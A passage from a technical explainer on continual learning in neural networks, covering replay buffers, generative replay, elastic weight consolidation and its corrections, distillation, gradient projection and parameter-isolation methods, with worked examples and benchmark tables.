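Madaan and colleagues adapted Dark Experience Replay by storing the projector's outputs instead of class scores. On Split CIFAR-100 with SimSiam, this raised accuracy by less than 2 points, to 77.3%. Their own method, LUMP, stores just the images and blends each current image with a random one from the buffer:

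x̃ = λ x_current + (1 − λ) x_buffer

The learner blends a current image with a stored one, giving the current image a random weight λ between 0 and 1 and the stored image the remaining weight. If λ is 0.7, a pixel with brightness 200 in the current image and 100 in the stored one becomes 170. The learner then trains on the blended images with the usual SimSiam or Barlow Twins loss, which needs no labels or extra penalty term.

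With 200 stored images, LUMP reached 82.3% accuracy on Split CIFAR-100 with 4.7 points of forgetting, less than half as much as naive training. The penalty on changes to important weights, which stores no images, came within about two points of LUMP's accuracy, and each result varied by about 1.3 points over three runs. The penalty did better than LUMP on Split CIFAR-10. Madaan and colleagues didn't test replay of unblended images, so it is unclear how much of LUMP's gain comes from blending and how much from the buffer.

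The July 2026 survey by Masip and colleagues describes several ways to choose examples without labels:

- Group the features into clusters and keep examples that represent each cluster.
- Keep some images whose features barely change under augmentation and some whose features change the most.
- Keep the images that the model's learned set of reference vectors represents worst.
- In a stream, keep the images that are least similar to one another, so that consecutive video frames don't fill the buffer.

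The survey does not compare these rules on a common basis. They all depend on the encoder's current features, so if the encoder represents two kinds of object similarly, a rule may leave one of them out.

### Why long training overfits a small buffer

Self-supervised losses need many passes over the data, and every pass repeats the stored examples. Suppose a task has 10,000 images, the buffer holds 500, and each batch is half task images and half buffer images. One pass over the task uses each stored image 20 times on average. After 500 passes, as in Fini and colleagues' experiments, each stored image has appeared about 10,000 times, compared with 500 for each current image.

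The network can then reduce the loss by learning details of those 500 images that don't help with other images of the same classes. Supervised training has the same problem if it runs long enough. *Rethinking Experience Replay* (2020) estimates that, with a buffer of 500 images, an image stored early in Split CIFAR-10 is replayed about 5,000 times. The paper's remedy is to store the original image and augment it anew each time, so that the network doesn't keep training on the same crop.

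Blending also varies the stored images. Masip and colleagues describe a successor to LUMP that adds augmentations of different strengths and favours flat minima. They also describe a method that adds noise to the old features used for distillation.

Replacing old examples sooner can help when data arrives in a stream. Cignoni and colleagues found that their method, CLA, worked better with a buffer that drops the oldest image than with reservoir sampling. If k images arrive at each step, an image stays in a buffer of size M for M/k steps. A replay batch of b images includes it with probability b/M at each step, so it appears b/k times on average, whatever the size of the buffer. Under reservoir sampling, a few early images can remain in the buffer and appear far more often. But dropping the oldest images eventually removes every earlier task. The method Memory Storyboard therefore combines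 a short-term buffer that drops its oldest images with a larger long-term reservoir.

### Generative replay

Lesort (2020), in *Continual Learning*, places stored and generated replay in one family, because both let the model compare old and new classes directly. The generated version, which Rao and colleagues trace to Shin and colleagues' Deep Generative Replay (2017), works as follows for a classifier:

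1. Train a classifier and a generator on the first task, save a copy of each and discard the data.
2. During the next task, produce images with the old generator and label them with the old classifier's predictions.
3. Train the classifier on these images together with the real images of the new task.
4. Train the generator on the same mixture, so that it can produce both old and new classes.
5. Save new copies and repeat for each further task.

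Errors accumulate because each generator learns the old tasks from the previous generator's output. By the fifth task, four generators in a row have copied the first task's images. If each generator loses 10% of the variety in those images, 66% is left (0.9⁴). Labels can degrade in the same way. If the classifier mislabels 3% of the images each time and the errors never cancel, about 11% of the labels are wrong by the fifth task. Later training cannot correct these errors because the original examples are gone. Stored examples don't degrade in this way because they are kept unchanged.

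Copying the model more often makes the problem worse, as it did for CURL. Rao and colleagues explain that the generated data then drift along with the model.

Prabhu and colleagues included generative replay in their one-pass class-incremental tests. On MNIST, generative replay reached 79.3% accuracy using 4.58 MB, while experience replay reached 83.2% with 0.39 MB of stored images. On CIFAR-10, generative replay reached 15.3%, about the same as naive training, using 34.5 MB, while experience replay reached 41.3% using 3.07 MB. With several passes over each MNIST task, Deep Generative Replay reached about 91%.

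Current image generators are far better than these, so the CIFAR-10 result doesn't show that photographs are too hard for generative replay. However, a large generator may take up much more storage than the images it replaces. If the generator is pretrained, the team also has to consider whether it was trained on images that the access rule forbids.

Generative replay complies with a ban on keeping the original inputs, but it could still break a stricter privacy rule if the generator has memorised some of them. Developers can check for copies by comparing generated images with their nearest originals, but they must do this before deleting the originals. If the only limit is on how much can be stored, keeping real examples is usually better.

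### Choosing buffer size, replay share and compute

The replay buffer should be as large as the access rule and the disk allow, because accuracy was still rising at Chaudhry and colleagues' limit of 13 images per class and at 30% of the training set in Hess and colleagues' 2026 experiments. If the buffer holds fewer than about three examples per class, it should also reserve slots for each class. Masip and colleagues report that even CLA, which uses distillation as well as replay, benefits from more compute only if it also has more replay data.

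Splitting each batch equally between current and replayed data is a reasonable starting point, but each old task's share shrinks as tasks accumulate. At the tenth task, the current task fills half of each batch and each of the nine old ones about 6%, whereas shuffling all the data together would give every task 10%. Masip and colleagues describe a study of image and text models with an unlimited replay buffer but limited compute, in which a larger share of replayed data gave a better balance between old and new knowledge. Replaying the buffer was critical, while replaying the original pre-training data had little effect.

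Drawing a large share of each batch from the buffer suits a large buffer. If 90% of each batch came from the buffer of 500 images in the earlier example, a single pass over the 10,000 new images would use each stored image 180 times. This number is worth calculating before training, so that the share or the number of passes can be lowered if stored images would be used far more often than current ones.

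In Chaudhry and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiments, naive training took 87 seconds, replay 116 and A-GEM 230. Replay doubled the number of images per step but added only a third to the training time, probably because batches of ten leave much of a graphics processor idle. With large batches, the training time could come closer to doubling. If the batch size is fixed, replayed examples replace new ones, so the comparison with naive training should include accuracy on the new task.

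### Signs that replay is failing

The following checks help to tell the common failures apart.

| Problem | How to recognise it | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Bias towards recent classes | The model labels old images as new classes, but does well when restricted to the classes of the right task | Balance the buffer, raise the replay share or classify by class averages |
| Missing classes | Some old classes have few or no examples in the buffer | Reserve slots for each class |
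| Memorised examples | Loss on the buffer is near zero while accuracy on other old examples keeps falling | Augment afresh at each use, enlarge the buffer or make fewer passes |
| Drifting generator | Generated images of old classes become blurred, repetitive or wrongly labelled from task to task | Save copies less often or keep some real examples |

Replay can still help when the loss on the buffer is near zero. Chaudhry and colleagues' networks memorised their stored digits and still did better than naive training. Detecting harmful memorisation requires old examples that never enter the buffer, and when the storage quota is small, each example held out for this check leaves one fewer for replay.

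## Protecting old knowledge without any earlier examples

A learner that is barred from storing or generating old examples may still be allowed to keep something calculated from the old data, such as the importance of each weight, the directions the old inputs used, or a copy of the old model. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which keeps the importance of each weight, is one of the oldest such methods for deep networks and is still a standard baseline.

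### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, start from a probability distribution over the weights instead of a single best setting. Statisticians call this distribution, given some data, the posterior. For two tasks with independent data, Bayes' rule gives

log p(θ | A, B) = log p(B | θ) + log p(θ | A) + constant

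where θ stands for all the weights. The first term on the right is minus the loss on task B. The second is the log posterior after task A, which contains everything that A's data can contribute. A learner that kept this distribution exactly could delete the data and still find the joint solution.

Nobody can store the exact posterior of a large network, so EWC replaces it with a Gaussian centred on the old weights, θ_A. Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, sets out the steps. The posterior has a peak at θ_A, so its slope there is zero and the leading term of the Taylor expansion is quadratic:

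−log p(θ | A) ≈ ½ (θ − θ_A)ᵀ H (θ − θ_A) + constant

EWC uses the curvature formula for forgetting as a penalty, estimating the curvature H with the Fisher information matrix F. To compute F, one samples a label for each old input from the model's predicted probabilities, multiplies the gradient of that label's log-probability by its transpose, and averages the resulting matrices. F requires only first derivatives but approximates the curvature near a minimum.

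For ResNet-18, which has about 11 million weights, the full matrix would take up roughly 500 terabytes at four bytes per entry. EWC therefore keeps only the diagonal, one number F_i per weight, and minimises

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σ_i F_i (θ_i − θ_{A,i})²

Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that pulls each weight back to its old value, with a stiffer spring for weights that mattered more to task A. In the strict derivation, λ is the number of examples in task A, but in practice researchers tune it. The learner has to store the old weights and their importances, which together take twice the space of the network.

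In the two-weight model, the weights after task A are (1, 1) and all four entries of F are 2, as in the Hessian. With λ = 1, the full matrix gives the penalty (w₁ + w₂ − 2)², which is A's loss. The sum of this penalty and B's loss, w₁², is smallest at (0, 2), the joint solution.

The diagonal gives the penalty (w₁ − 1)² + (w₂ − 1)² instead. The minimum is now (0.5, 1), where the model predicts 1.5 for A and 0.5 for B, so it solves neither task. Changing λ doesn't help, because solving A requires w₂ to rise as w₁ falls, but B's loss doesn't depend on w₂ and the penalty holds it at 1. The error on A is 1/(1 + λ) and the error on B is λ/(1 + λ), so they always add up to 1.

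### The first experiments

Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested EWC on permuted MNIST. Plain gradient descent forgot the earlier permutations. Penalizing changes to every weight equally reduced forgetting but left the network too little freedom to learn the second task. EWC learned the new permutations while its error on the old ones rose only modestly. A 2025 replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues, also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, again found that EWC forgot much less than naive training but learned new tasks slightly more slowly.

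The second test used sets of ten Atari video games. A score of 1 on a game meant human level or better, so the maximum total was 10. Without EWC, the total stayed below 1 because the agent never learned to play more than one game at a time. With EWC, it learned several, but it scored less than ten separate networks would have. The test allowed some revisiting, since the schedule returned to the same games several times and the agent kept a short-term replay buffer for each game it recognised. The agent also had a few weights specific to each game.

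Kirkpatrick and colleagues also checked the importance estimates by adding noise to the weights of an agent trained on one game. Noise restricted to directions that the Fisher matrix marked as irrelevant hurt the score as much as noise that was merely smaller in the important directions, though it should have done no damage if the estimates were accurate. They concluded that EWC underestimates how much certain weights matter.

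### Corrections to the penalty

The original EWC paper suggests adding a penalty after each task, centred on that task's final weights. Huszár shows that from the third task onwards this counts the earliest data twice. Suppose a model has a single weight w, and the losses on tasks A and B are w² and (w − 2)². After A the weight is 0, and training on B with EWC moves it to 1, which minimises the sum of the two losses. The sum of penalties centred on 0 and 1 then has its minimum at 0.5, which favours A. A single penalty centred on the latest weights, with the importances added together, keeps the minimum at 1 and keeps storage constant as tasks accumulate.

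Papers also differ in how they calculate the importances, often without saying so. According to *Three scenarios for continual learning* (2019), the original experiments used the true Fisher matrix, but the original paper didn't specify how it was calculated. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) compared five versions of the calculation on CIFAR-10, split into five tasks with the task identity given, and averaged each result over 30 runs.

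| How EWC calculates importance | Final accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| All possible labels, weighted by the model's probabilities | 84.9% | 972 s |
| The same, on only 500 old examples | 84.6% | 668 s |
| One label per example, drawn from the model's probabilities | 83.8% | 817 s |
| The true label only (the "empirical" Fisher) | 83.3% | 817 s |
| The true labels, squaring the summed gradient of each batch | 83.4% | 667 s |
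| No EWC | 69.5% | 627 s |

The exact calculation on 500 examples was nearly as accurate as the one on all the data and took much less time. The batch version is probably the most common because popular software libraries use it, but it can hide a weight's importance when gradients from different examples cancel. If two examples have gradients of 3 and −3 for a weight, each square is 9, but the square of their sum is zero. On Split MNIST, the batch version needed a λ orders of magnitude larger than the exact one. A λ copied from a paper that used the exact version can therefore be too small to protect old knowledge in the batch version.

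Importance based on true labels is also too small when the model fits the old data well. In *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, Liu and Chang (2026) trace this to the softmax gradient, which is p_c − 1 for the correct class. If the model gives the correct class of two a probability of 0.99, the squared gradient is only 0.0001, so the example adds almost nothing to the importances, even though later training can still make the model get it wrong. Averaging over both possible labels, as in the exact version, gives p_c(1 − p_c), or 0.0099, which is 99 times as much but still small. In the two-weight model, A's error is zero after training, so the version with true labels gives both weights an importance of zero. EWC then has no effect, and training ends at (0, 1), as in naive training.

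Liu and Chang's method, EWC-DR, reverses the sign of every class score while calculating the importances. The confident example then behaves like a confident mistake and contributes 0.98. They tested the method on CIFAR-100 without stored examples or task identity. One setup had ten tasks of ten classes each. In the other, the model learned 50 classes first and then five at a time. The table gives final accuracy in percent.

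| Method | Ten equal tasks | 50 classes first, then ten tasks |
|---|---|---|
| EWC | 10.6 | 11.5 |
| Synaptic Intelligence | 9.9 | 11.3 |
| Memory Aware Synapses | 23.4 | 29.1 |
| EWC-DR | 29.4 | 44.9 |

Memory Aware Synapses measures how strongly each weight affects the size of the model's output, so it doesn't need labels. Liu and Chang argue that the method also protects weights that produce large negative scores, which hardly affect the predicted probabilities.

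With ten equal tasks, plain EWC scored about the same as a model that classified the last ten classes perfectly and got everything else wrong. Some of EWC-DR's advantage may come from tuning, because Liu and Chang report a search over λ for EWC-DR but not for EWC. They also built their experiments on PyCIL, a library that van de Ven lists as using the batch version. The second setup favours methods that resist change, since half of the classes arrive at the start.

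Liu and Chang also took a pre-trained model for images and text and trained it on four tasks in sequence. On the second task, a test of statements about pairs of photographs, EWC lost 91% of its gain and EWC-DR lost 27%. The two methods learned each new task about equally well, so weaker learning doesn't explain why EWC-DR forgot less. EWC-DR still lost half of its gain on the first task.

*Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* (Wiest, November 2026) finds the same weakness beyond classification. EWC with true labels weights each old example by the squared size of its loss gradient with respect to the output, so well-fitted examples count for little and mislabelled ones can dominate. In a small test with 5% of the labels flipped, the flipped examples supplied 78% of the total importance. Wiest's method, IEWC, cut their share to 5% by dividing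 each example's contribution by the squared size of that gradient plus a small constant.

On ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other renditions of ImageNet classes, IEWC reached 63.3% accuracy, EWC 59.8% and EWC-DR 56.9%, so reversing the scores doesn't always improve on plain EWC. These figures come from the best configuration of each method. When Wiest chose λ on validation data and then ran each method once on the test set, IEWC beat EWC by 2.0 points (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 3.1). On a sequence of language tasks, IEWC and EWC performed about equally.

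Neither correction restores the terms for pairs of weights that the diagonal leaves out. If A's error in the two-weight model were tiny but not zero, IEWC would again give both weights a positive importance, and its diagonal penalty would still hold w₂ at 1. Wiest adds that any fixed matrix describes the network at the old weights and doesn't account for how sensitivity changes as the weights move away.

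### Synaptic Intelligence

Synaptic Intelligence estimates importance during training instead of at the end. Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017), in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, multiply each weight's gradient by its change at every step and add up the results. With the sign reversed, the sum ω_k is the share of the fall in the loss due to weight k. Dividing by the squared distance that the weight moved during the task, Δ_k², gives

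Ω_k = ω_k / (Δ_k² + ξ)

where the small constant ξ prevents division by zero. Later training penalises changes in proportion to Ω_k.

In the two-weight model, training on A lowers the loss from 4 to 0. With very small steps, each weight accounts for half of that drop and moves by 1, so both importances are 2 if we ignore ξ. These are the correct diagonal curvatures, which the true-label version of EWC missed because it is computed only at the end of training. But the penalty is again diagonal, so no setting of its strength leads to (0, 2).

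Synaptic Intelligence performed about as well as EWC on permuted MNIST. On CIFAR-10 followed by five groups of ten CIFAR-100 classes, with a separate head for each task, it beat naive training on every task except the last. The method needs only a loss, so it also works without labels. Madaan and colleagues used it as the weight penalty for SimSiam, where it performed almost as well as their replay method.

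### Learning without Forgetting

Learning without Forgetting keeps a copy of the old model and stores no importances. It passes each new input through the copy and treats the outputs as extra targets:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + λ Σ_x D(f_old(x), f_θ(x))

Here x runs over the new task's inputs, and D measures the difference between the old model's outputs and the current ones. The learner can change any weight as long as the two sets of outputs stay similar. Each new example requires an extra pass through the old network.

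In the two-weight model, the old weights (1, 1) give an output of 1 for B's input, (1, 0), while B's target is 0. With equal weighting, the loss is w₁² + (w₁ − 1)², which is smallest at w₁ = 0.5. Neither term depends on w₂ because the second entry of B's input is zero, so training ends at (0.5, 1), the same point as with diagonal EWC. Here, though, nothing holds w₂ in place, and it stays at 1 only because the new inputs contain no information about it.

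Distilling on A's input instead of B's would fix this without A's label. The old model gives the correct output of 2 for (1, 1), and training with that as the extra target ends at (0, 2). How well a substitute input works depends on how closely it matches A's. With (1, 2) in place of (1, 1), the old model's output is 3, and training ends at (0, 1.5), where the prediction for A is 1.5 instead of 2. When a rule forbids using the original inputs, unlabelled public data can therefore help if they resemble those inputs.

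In a classifier, old and new classes usually have separate outputs, so the old model's targets don't have to conflict with the new labels. This suits task-incremental learning but not class-incremental learning, as the Split MNIST results showed.

### Projecting updates away from old inputs

Projection methods remove the harmful part of each update instead of adding a penalty. When the weights of a linear model change by Δ, its output for an old input x changes by Δ · x, which is zero if Δ is orthogonal to x. Orthogonal gradient descent extends this to deep networks by storing the gradients of the old model's outputs on a sample of old examples. It turns them into perpendicular directions u_k of length 1 and replaces each new gradient g with

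g − Σ_k (g · u_k) u_k

Task A has only one direction, (1, 1), scaled to length 1. At the weights (1, 1), B's gradient is (2, 0). Its part along A's direction is (1, 1), and removing that leaves (1, −1). With a step size of 0.25, the weights move to (0.75, 1.25) and continue along the same line to (0, 2). A's prediction stays at 2 throughout. A-GEM ended at (0, 1.5) because it uses the gradient of A's loss, which is zero while A is still correct. Projection uses the gradient of A's output, which is never zero, so it protects A from the first step. But learning is slower, since B's error falls by a quarter at each step instead of a half.

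Stored gradients take up a lot of space. For ResNet-18, one takes about 45 megabytes, so 100 take 4.5 gigabytes. Stored gradients also become less accurate as the network changes, because they were computed at the old weights.

After each task, gradient projection memory passes a sample of examples through the network, collects the vectors that enter each layer, and keeps the few directions that account for most of their variation. Later updates to each layer must be orthogonal to its stored directions. If an old input lies entirely within the stored directions at every layer, the network's output for it doesn't change, however far the weights move. A layer with 512 inputs needs at most 512 directions of 512 numbers each, or 1 MiB.

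The stored directions can still reveal old data. In the two-weight model, the stored direction is A's input, apart from its length and sign. A privacy rule that forbids recoverable records therefore applies to stored directions too.

Each task uses up some of the free directions. After tasks A and B, the inputs (1, 1) and (1, 0) span the whole plane, so the projection reduces every later gradient to zero and the model can't learn a third task that needs different weights. In a layer with 512 inputs, if each task takes 40 new directions, 32 are left after 12 tasks. Related tasks share directions, so they use them up more slowly. Storing fewer directions per task also leaves more of them free, but causes some forgetting.

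Liu and Chang ran gradient projection memory on CIFAR-100 without task identity, starting with 50 classes and adding ten tasks of five classes each. Its accuracy, averaged over all stages, was 37.8%, compared with 27.0% for EWC and 60.9% for EWC-DR. Adam-NSCL, a related projection method, reached 12.7%. Keeping old outputs fixed doesn't put old and new classes on a common scale, so these scores are a poor guide to how the methods perform when task identity is available.

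### Distillation for encoders without labels

Learning without Forgetting compares class outputs, which a self-supervised encoder doesn't have. The simplest substitute is to make the current features match the old model's features on the new images. According to Masip and colleagues, this keeps the encoder too close to the old model and severely limits what it can learn.

The cat-and-dog thought experiment shows why. If training swaps the two features, so that (3, 1) becomes (1, 3), the encoder has lost no information, but direct matching penalises the change heavily. CaSSLe and projected functional regularisation (PFR) therefore place a small learned network g, a projector, between the two models:

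L = L_self-supervised + D(g(f_new(x)), f_old(x))

The projector can learn to swap the features back, so this change adds no loss. The encoder can also add new features, as long as g can still recover the old ones. In the two-weight model, the output can serve as a feature. Its old value for B's input is 1, and direct matching would force w₁ to stay at 1. A projector that multiplies by a constant lets w₁ fall to 0.5, because multiplying by 2 restores the old value. It does not let w₁ fall to 0, because no multiplier can turn 0 back into 1.

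CaSSLe compares the outputs of the projector that the self-supervised method already uses, while PFR compares the encoder's features. Marczak and colleagues evaluated both methods with a nearest-neighbour classifier. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the gain over naive training in percentage points in brackets. SupCon is the supervised contrastive loss.

| Training | CIFAR-10, 5 tasks | CIFAR-100, 5 tasks | CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | ImageNet-100, 5 tasks |
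|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins with CaSSLe | 80.9 (+4.7) | 58.6 (+4.5) | 49.3 (+9.3) | 64.9 (+7.9) |
| Barlow Twins with PFR | 78.8 (+2.6) | 57.2 (+3.1) | 46.0 (+6.0) | 61.1 (+4.1) |
| SupCon with CaSSLe | 75.1 (+14.7) | 61.1 (+11.7) | 49.2 (+19.2) | 70.4 (+12.8) |
| SupCon with PFR | 78.1 (+17.7) | 57.0 (+7.6) | 51.2 (+21.2) | 68.0 (+10.4) |

On both CIFAR-100 sequences, each method gained more with 20 tasks than with five, but the totals were still lower with 20. The methods also helped encoders trained with labels, and SupCon encoders gained more than Barlow Twins encoders.

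Results for supervised networks with an extra projector support using a learned mapping. Learning without Forgetting lowered their accuracy by 3.2 points on five-task CIFAR-100 and 2.0 points on ImageNet-100, while PFR raised it by 1.7 and 2.8 points. On ordinary supervised networks, which forget much more, Learning without Forgetting raised accuracy by 17.6 points on the same CIFAR-100 sequence.

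CaSSLe and PFR both require storing the old model, running it on the new images, and knowing when a task ends. Because both methods let the features change, an old classifier or stored class averages may no longer fit the new features. Both also preserve only what the old model learned, so they don't replace training on old and new data together.

### UCLIR

UCLIR, a November 2026 method by Aouaidjia and colleagues, changes the network so that the diagonal penalty leaves out fewer pairs of weights. It trains several separate autoencoders (networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it) and applies EWC to each. One version, LevelNets, uses three autoencoders with different filter sizes, all trained on the whole image. The other, SideNets, uses five autoencoders, one for each corner of the image and one for the centre.

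Each autoencoder has its own reconstruction loss, which weights in the other autoencoders don't affect. The curvature for any pair of weights in different autoencoders is therefore zero, so EWC loses nothing by ignoring it. But EWC also ignores the many pairs within each autoencoder, where the curvature may not be zero.

After training, a linear classifier takes the combined features as input. The table gives its accuracy in percent when it chooses among all the classes.

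| Dataset | LevelNets | SideNets | Best competitor shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST | 97.7 | 97.8 | iCaRL, 94.6 |
| Split CIFAR-10 | 61.2 | 54.9 | iCaRL, 49.0 |
| Split Tiny ImageNet | 21.3 | 12.7 | Co²L, a contrastive replay method, 13.9 |

These comparisons give UCLIR an advantage, because its classifier was fitted on labelled examples of all the classes at once, while most of the supervised competitors had to learn their heads in sequence. The MNIST scores are barely above the 97% that a nearest-neighbour classifier reached on raw pixels. When the classifier received the task identity, UCLIR scored 80.9% on CIFAR-10, about 10 points below simple replay.

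A sequence of five different datasets compares LevelNets with naive training more directly. With the task identity, LevelNets reached 72.4% and naive training 55.8%. Without it, LevelNets reached 68.2% and naive training 69.3%, so the protection did not help in that case.

It is also unclear whether splitting the network causes the gains, because the experiments don't include a single autoencoder of the same total size with the same penalty. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of LevelNets varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 9.6 points. The same three-part design scored 61.2% in the main comparison but 84.1% in a separate test of how many autoencoders are needed, where just one of its parts scored 65.5%. Aouaidjia and colleagues acknowledge the variation between runs, the extra computation and the small scale of the datasets.

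### Detecting failure without the old data

A learner without old examples can't measure its forgetting directly, but some failures show up during training on the current task. One check is to compare the protected model with a copy trained without protection. If the protected model does clearly worse on the new task, the penalty is too strong. If the two models have almost the same weights, the protection isn't working. Other failures appear only on old test data, which the access rule may allow for evaluation even if it forbids training on it.

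| Remedy | When it fails | Symptom on current data | Symptom on old test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC with true labels | The old model fitted its data very well | Importances near zero, weights move as in naive training | Accuracy falls as in naive training |
| Any diagonal penalty | Old answers depend on combinations of weights | A stronger penalty hurts the new task | Accuracy improves only as the new task gets worse |
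| Learning without Forgetting | New inputs differ greatly from old ones | None, since the old model's outputs can match perfectly | Accuracy falls despite a low distillation loss |
| Gradient projection | Earlier tasks have used most directions | Projection removes nearly all of the gradient, and the new task's loss stops falling | Accuracy stays high |
| CaSSLe and PFR | The system can't refit its classifier | None | The old classifier fails but a new probe works |
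| UCLIR | Weights within an autoencoder depend on one another, or a run goes badly | Reconstruction may still look good | A new probe does no better than after naive training, or varies widely between runs |

To fix a bias towards recent classes, the learner needs the task identity, some information about the old classes, or a classifier that doesn't depend on scores learned in sequence. A stronger penalty or more projection won't fix it.

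## Giving tasks separate parameters or freezing the encoder

Later training can't reduce performance on an old task if it never changes the weights that the task uses. One way to ensure this is to give each task its own weights, and another is to freeze a large pre-trained encoder and train only small additions to it. Neither approach needs old examples.

### New columns, pruned weights and learned masks

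Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Progressive Neural Networks*, add a complete new network, called a column, for every task. They freeze the earlier columns and let the new one read their features through side connections. The features of layer i in column k are

h_{i,k} = f(W_{i,k} h_{i−1,k} + Σ_{j<k} U_{i,k,j} h_{i−1,j})

where W connects the layers within a column, U brings in features from the older column j, and f sets negative values to zero. Connections run only from old columns to new ones, so training a new column can't change an old answer.

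Rusu and colleagues tested whether features learned on earlier video games help with new ones. They compared the average score during training with the score of a network trained only on the new game. On variants of Pong, a two-column network averaged 209% of this baseline, and a network with ordinary fine-tuning averaged 181%. On Atari games the two were almost equal, at 132% and 133%.

The network gains one column per task, but the number of side connections grows faster because each new column connects to all the earlier ones. Ten tasks make 45 pairs of columns, and 20 tasks make 190. *LLM-Guided Compositional Continual Learning for Robot Manipulation with Gated Low-Rank Experts* (2026) replaces each d × d connection with two thin matrices holding 2rd numbers in total. With d = 512 and r = 8, this reduces 262,144 numbers to 8,192. The paper also gives each old column a learned gate, since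 features from unrelated tasks can make the new column perform worse than if it had learned alone.

PackNet fits several tasks into a network of fixed size. Mallya and Lazebnik (2017), in *PackNet*, proceed as follows:

1. Train the network on the first task.
2. Set the smallest weights in each layer to zero, usually 50% or 75% of them.
3. Retrain the remaining weights briefly to recover accuracy, then freeze them.
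4. Train the freed weights on the next task, which also uses the frozen ones.
5. Prune and retrain the new task's weights in the same way, and repeat for each further task.

In the two-weight model, training on A gives (1, 1), so the pruning rule has no basis for choosing between the weights. Removing either one preserves A perfectly, but the model can learn B only if w₁ is removed. In that case, retraining moves w₂ to 2. Task B then trains w₁, which is already correct at 0, and the model ends at the joint solution (0, 2). If the rule removes w₂, retraining moves w₁ to 2, where it is frozen. The prediction for B then stays at 2 instead of 0 because w₂ has no effect on it.

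Mallya and Lazebnik started with a VGG-16 network trained on ImageNet and added three tasks, classifying birds, cars and flowers. The table gives error rates in percent, averaged over the orders in which they added the tasks.

| Task | New head on frozen features | Learning without Forgetting | PackNet | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 28.4 | 39.2 | 29.3 | 28.4 |
| Birds | 36.8 | 30.4 | 25.7 | 22.6 |
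| Cars | 56.4 | 23.0 | 18.1 | 14.0 |
| Flowers | 20.5 | 15.2 | 10.1 | 8.7 |
| Total size | 562 MB | 562 MB | 595 MB | 2,173 MB |

The initial pruning raised PackNet's ImageNet error by 0.9 points, and later tasks did not increase it further. PackNet has to store which task first used each weight. With four tasks, this takes two bits per weight, or about 34 MB in total.

However, the free weights run out as tasks are added. About 67 million remained after ImageNet, 50 million after the second task and 37 million after the third. The error on cars was 16.0% when it was the first task added and 19.9% when it was the last. Mallya and Lazebnik suggest adding the hardest or least related task first.

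HAT, or hard attention to the task, learns which units to reserve instead of pruning by a fixed percentage. Serrà, Surís and colleagues (2018), in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting with Hard Attention to the Task*, multiply each hidden unit's output by a mask value a = σ(se). Here e is a learned number for that unit and task, and σ squeezes its input into the range from 0 to 1. Raising the scale s during training pushes the mask values towards 0 or 1. After each task, the method keeps the highest value that any task so far has given each unit. It then multiplies the gradient of the weight between units i and j by

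1 − min(a_i, a_j)

If earlier tasks used both units, the multiplier is 0 and the weight stays fixed. If they used only one, the weight can change without affecting the old tasks, because their masks switch the other unit off. A penalty discourages each task from using new units but doesn't apply to units that earlier tasks already use. The test network had 4,544 hidden units, so one task's mask takes about 18 KB, compared with 28 MB for the weights.

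Serrà and colleagues trained on eight image datasets in sequence, using the same number of weights for every method. They measured how far accuracy above chance fell short of that from joint training. The shortfall was 6% for HAT, 11% for progressive networks, 25% for elastic weight consolidation and 66% for naive training. Although they call this measure a forgetting ratio, progressive networks can't forget, so their 11% must come from weaker learning. Dividing a fixed number of weights among eight columns in advance leaves each column small.

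Freezing also prevents old tasks from benefiting from later ones, so backward transfer can't rise above zero. PackNet's weak result on the held-out task used by Hess, Verwimp and colleagues suggests that new tasks may also gain less from old ones. Retaining old tasks exactly requires freezing more than the weights. Mallya and Lazebnik also fix the biases and batch-normalisation running averages after the first task, because changing them would alter old outputs.

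### Choosing the right parameters at test time

All three methods require choosing which column or mask to use for each input. In the example where PackNet fixed w₁ at 2, a mask that ignored w₁ for task B would give the correct answer of 0. But the model would then have to identify (1, 0) as an input from task B, because task A's weights still give 2.

One solution is to run the input through every task's mask and take the highest score. This multiplies the work by the number of tasks, and a network trained on one task may give high scores to inputs from another. On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, Kim and colleagues measured 84.0% accuracy for HAT with the task identity and 41.1% without it. Training each task with the out-of-distribution detector CSI raised the accuracy without the task identity to 63.3%. Rescaling each task's scores with a small buffer of stored old examples raised it to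 65.2%. *On the Discrimination and Consistency for Exemplar-Free Class Incremental Learning* (2025) still builds on the combination of HAT and out-of-distribution detection.

HAT with CSI reached 94.3% accuracy on 20 tasks when given the task identity and 54.6% without it. Perfectly protecting each task from forgetting is therefore of limited use when the system has to guess the task.

### Frozen encoders, prompts and class means

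A large pre-trained encoder may already have features that suit the new tasks, so many recent methods freeze it and train only small additions, such as prompts or adapters. Prompts are learned vectors that a transformer takes as input along with the image's patches. Adapters are small trainable modules inside the frozen network.

L2P chooses prompts for each image from a shared pool (*When Classes Evolve*, 2026), while DualPrompt separates prompts shared by all tasks from task-specific ones. EASE adds adapters for each task and, according to *Mixture of Noise for Pre-Trained Model-Based Class-Incremental Learning* (2025), follows the idea of network expansion. Separate adapters protect old tasks exactly but take up more space with each new task, whereas a shared pool stays small but lets later training change prompts that old tasks use.

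The simplest classifier to add to a frozen encoder is a class-mean classifier, which requires no gradient descent. It stores the average feature vector of each class and assigns a new image to the class whose average is nearest. iCaRL classifies similarly, but must recompute its averages from stored examples because its encoder keeps changing.

Suppose a frozen encoder gives two cats the features (3, 1) and (5, 1), and two dogs (1, 3) and (1, 5). The class means are (4, 1) and (1, 4). Two horses then arrive with features (4, 4) and (6, 4), which adds a third mean at (5, 4). The first two means stay the same because the frozen encoder still gives the cats and dogs the same features.

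| Test image of a cat | Squared distance to cat mean | To dog mean | To horse mean | Answer before horses | Answer after horses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | 2 | 8 | 8 | Cat | Cat |
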